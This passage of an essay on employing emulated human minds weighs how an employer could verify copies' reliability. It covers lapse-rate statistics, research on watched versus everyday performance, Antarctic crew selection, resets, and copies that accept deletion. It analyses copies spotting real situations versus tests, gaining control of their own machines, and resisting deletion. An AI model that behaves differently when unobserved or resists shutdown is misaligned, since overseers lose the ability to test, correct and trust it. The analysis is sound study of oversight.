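If a copy has a chance p of failing each trial, the chance of n clean trials is below 5% when np is greater than the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after n clean trials, the employer can be 95% confident that p is no more than about 3/n.

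The table applies this limit to the earlier example of a million copies making ten decisions a day each.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the chance of a lapse per decision | Lapses the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one person's forty-year career) | 3 in 100,000 | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 a year |

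Three million clean trials provide thirty times as much evidence as a spotless career, but the workforce could still average ten lapses a day. To be confident that it will average no more than one lapse over a given period, the employer needs three times as many clean trials as the workforce will make decisions in that period. Assurance for one year therefore takes the whole workforce three years of work. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed could finish in about 26 hours, but the employer would still have to pay for the computing.

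An average of one lapse a year is too many where a single lapse would be a disaster. Showing that the chance of any lapse during the year is below 10% takes about 28 times as many test decisions as the mind would make in that year.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. If the software has no random element, repeating one trial from the same saved state three million times gives the employer only one observation. The employer has to vary the payments, the copies' moods and what has happened to them that day.

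Staged situations need far fewer trials. The workforce in the earlier example met frightening forged orders ten times a day, but three million ordinary trials would include only about three such orders. If the employer staged 1,000 different forged orders and the copies resisted all of them, the upper limit on the lapse rate would be 0.3% per order, or about 11 lapses a year. For that trigger, 1,000 staged trials are much more informative than three million ordinary ones, but they don't test other triggers.

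### Watched work and everyday work

People also behave differently when they know someone is assessing them. In 1988 the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli distinguished between typical performance, which is what people do from day to day, and maximum performance. People show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, have accepted an instruction to try hard, and need to keep up the effort only briefly. Most tests meet all three conditions.

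*Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) tested how being watched affects people doing a dull job. It asked 138 students to look up prices on two hardware retailers' websites for an hour and a half. The students worked alone on computers with games and open internet access, and software recorded what they did. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left.

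| | Before the visit | During the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Students' output during the visit correlated .65 with their output before it and .49 with their output after it. Their output in the two unwatched periods correlated .73, although those periods were further apart in time.

The visit also changed what the students' output measured. Knowledge of computers and searching predicted output better while the experimenter was watching (.50) than when nobody was there (.33 and .25). The share of time a student spent on the task predicted output better when nobody was there (.59 and .55) than during the visit (.41). So an employer who tests copies openly to find out how diligent they are will mostly learn how skilled they are.

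The pattern from the five-minute laboratory test also appeared over a longer period in a real setting. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) had 167 business students in Canada rate one another's teamwork in ordinary conditions and over a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both ratings, while motivation predicted only the one from ordinary conditions.

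Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the research and estimated the correlation between typical and maximum performance at .42. By the odds formula, someone who is above the median when watched has about a 64% chance of being above it in everyday work. The estimate is an average, and the correlation varied with task complexity, how researchers measured performance, and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

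Caplan's trial copies, whose survival depends on their work, would be an extreme case of maximum performance. Shulman's employer can measure typical performance better by using Klehe and Anderson's method. It can record everything without announcing a test, and let the copies do months of boring work. Firms cannot watch human applicants this way before hiring them.

### Copies that suspect a test

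Unless the employer deceived the template, she knew about the testing scheme before she was scanned, so every copy of her remembers that employers stage situations. A copy that finds an unguarded fortune will wonder whether it is a test, however well the employer hides its tests.

The copy's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless, and even useful, as long as it can never tell, because it will then treat the real fortune as it treats the staged ones. Problems arise if something shows the copy that the work is real. A customer might mention an event that no employer could have scripted, or the copy might gain control of the machines it runs on, after which it no longer matters whether anyone is watching. Suppose one decision in 100,000 comes with proof that it is real. A workforce making 10 million decisions a day would face 100 such decisions daily, and none would appear in the tests,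 however many million the employer runs.

Tests also leave out situations that nobody thought of. The psychiatrists who underestimated obedience in Milgram's experiment would have had little reason to put an insistent scientist on a list of dangers. The employer can add each surprise to the list after it happens, which may be good enough for payment fraud but not for a copy in charge of a laboratory's viruses.

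### Choosing crews for Antarctica and for space

For decades, governments have chosen people for strange workplaces using the kind of evidence an employer would have before running any copies. An Antarctic station in winter is one of the closest human parallels, because the crew live and work with the same few people and can't leave.

Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, in *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments* (2000), examined 657 American men who spent a winter in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. During screening, the men answered questionnaires about their background, personality and what they needed from other people. The researchers compared these answers with later ratings by crewmates and supervisors, and with the men's own reports of depression. The questionnaire answers, crew size and harshness of the station together explained 9% to 17% of the differences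 in performance. This is equivalent to a correlation of .30 to .41, about the same as the upper limits proposed for how well traits predict behavior in the debate over Mischel's book.

Some of the predictors would have misled an employer. Men who were low in conscientiousness did better on more than one measure. A companion paper by Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, reports that crewmates and supervisors gave men with a strong need for order lower ratings for emotional stability and leadership, and men with a strong need for achievement lower ratings for getting on with others. The researchers suggest that such men were frustrated by broken equipment, missing supplies and slow replies from outside. If they are right, a firm that had copied the most orderly candidate would have staffed the station with people prone to the same frustration.

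Palinkas and colleagues concluded that "few, if any, traits" were useful predictors of how someone would do over the winter. That is a little too strong a verdict on screening, because Navy psychologists and psychiatrists had already passed all these men as fit to go. The least suitable men were probably missing from the data, and it is harder to find differences among people who are all fairly suitable.

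*Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel* (Grant, Eriksen and colleagues, 2007) reported more encouraging results from 348 applicants to the British Antarctic Survey, who completed nine psychological questionnaires that the selection panel never saw. Station commanders later reported on 140 of those who went. The people they considered exceptionally well adapted had scored higher on openness (an odds ratio of 5.2), and those they rated poor had scored higher on defensive hostility (4.2). The panel's choices hardly agreed with the questionnaire results, and Grant and colleagues concluded that adding the questionnaires would improve the odds of choosing well. With so many scales and only 140 reports, some of the links may be due to chance. Also, according to Hanson, docile people tend to be low in openness.

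Screening seems better at spotting people who will become unhappy. Among Japanese expedition members, *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* found that only neuroticism and mild depressive symptoms before departure predicted depression in Antarctica. This matters to an employer who wants docile copies, since docility is mainly associated with neuroticism.

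Two other findings support Shulman's idea of testing people in the workplace itself. Personality and ways of coping predicted mood and ratings better when researchers measured them during the winter rather than beforehand, though depression may also change how a man describes his personality. At the South Pole, moods were worse in the second half of the winter than in the first, perhaps because people realised how much was still to come. A trial that ended halfway would have missed this, so an employer has to test copies for as long as it plans to run them.

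The evidence from spaceflight is more limited. Rose (1994), in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness*, found that five personality scales were related to the effectiveness of 65 NASA astronauts. But the traits that suit one extreme workplace may not suit another. *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments* reports that astronauts consistently score high on achievement motivation, which seems to matter less in Antarctica. Space agencies designed their current selection methods for flights in low Earth orbit, and according to *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, it is still an open question which characteristics would make someone suitable for a longer mission.

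### What a reset throws away

In the same comments on Econlib, another reader imagined switching on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching it off again. Hanson replied that in many jobs "workers learn usefully over time about customers, tools, suppliers". Ruth learns which suppliers send the same invoice twice and what a genuine order from her director looks like. Resetting her copies erases this knowledge and makes them worse at preventing fraud, which the employer fears most.

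Suppose a copy needs 20 days to learn a job. If the employer deletes it after 25, it spends four-fifths of its life learning. Shulman proposes saving a new state once the copy has learned what it needs, and starting the short-lived workers from that state. But the new state is a slightly different mind from the one the employer tested, and its knowledge goes out of date. If the employer has one copy learn for 20 days every three months and saves the result each time, after ten years the saved state has lived through 800 extra days. It drifts at about a fifth of the speed of a copy that runs continuously, and the employer has to repeat its tests forty times.

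Testing takes more work when copies do different jobs. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind, and that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. The employer could keep a separate saved state for every job, but would then have to test each one. Handover notes would take less work. A copy can write down that a supplier always bills twice, but it's harder to explain why an order looked wrong, and a copy that has been fooled may pass the deception on to its successors.

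How much an employer loses by resetting copies depends mostly on how often resets are necessary. Shulman's most productive copies live for less than an hour, but preventing drift may not require resets that frequent. In both of the earlier illustrative models, a copy's traits still correlate .96 or .97 with its template's after a year. If emulated work changes people no faster than ordinary life does, the employer could reset copies once a year, lose about 5% of their time to learning, and avoid most of the drift. If emulated work changes people much faster, the employer would have to reset them more often and lose more knowledge. The employer can find out how fast copies change by testing copies of different ages.

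### Copies that accept deletion

The scheme also needs copies that let the employer delete them. Shulman suggests two kinds of people who might. Some believe that survival depends on psychological similarity, so that being replaced by a copy from last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others would see deletion as a real death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a perfect duplicate elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. As he points out, that question concerns a person's own successor. A copy facing deletion would have to take the same comfort from other copies that had not lived through its last week.

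Accepting deletion is a disposition like any other, but ordinary life gives people no occasion to show it, and a philosophical opinion in a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a copy will do when it faces deletion. Requiring this disposition also shrinks the pool of candidates. If, for illustration, one person in 1,000 is diligent enough and one in 100 would accept deletion, and the two traits are unrelated, only one in 100,000 is suitable. Evolution and culture have long pushed people towards loyalty to their teams, so Hanson suspects on Overcoming Bias that pushing further would weaken other traits, such as mental agility. He thinks ems could instead agree beforehand to a contract under which they end when they can no longer pay their way. This would take much less selection than devotion to a group, though a copy would still have to honour the contract when the time came.

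The employer can at least test this disposition without pretending, because it can tell a copy that its time is up, watch what it does, and then delete it. Even a copy that suspects a test will be deleted. But a copy has more to lose the longer it has lived. One that wakes up, writes a letter and stops may not mind, while one that has spent a year with the same customers and colleagues might. Copies are therefore most likely to resist yearly resets, which preserve the most knowledge.

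An employer that resets a million copies every year would need three million peaceful test deletions to be confident of at most about one refusal a year, and each test copy would have to live its full year first. If copies are conscious, which Caplan doubts, the employer would be creating three million people and ending their lives to check that they didn't object. Salamon conceded that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing.
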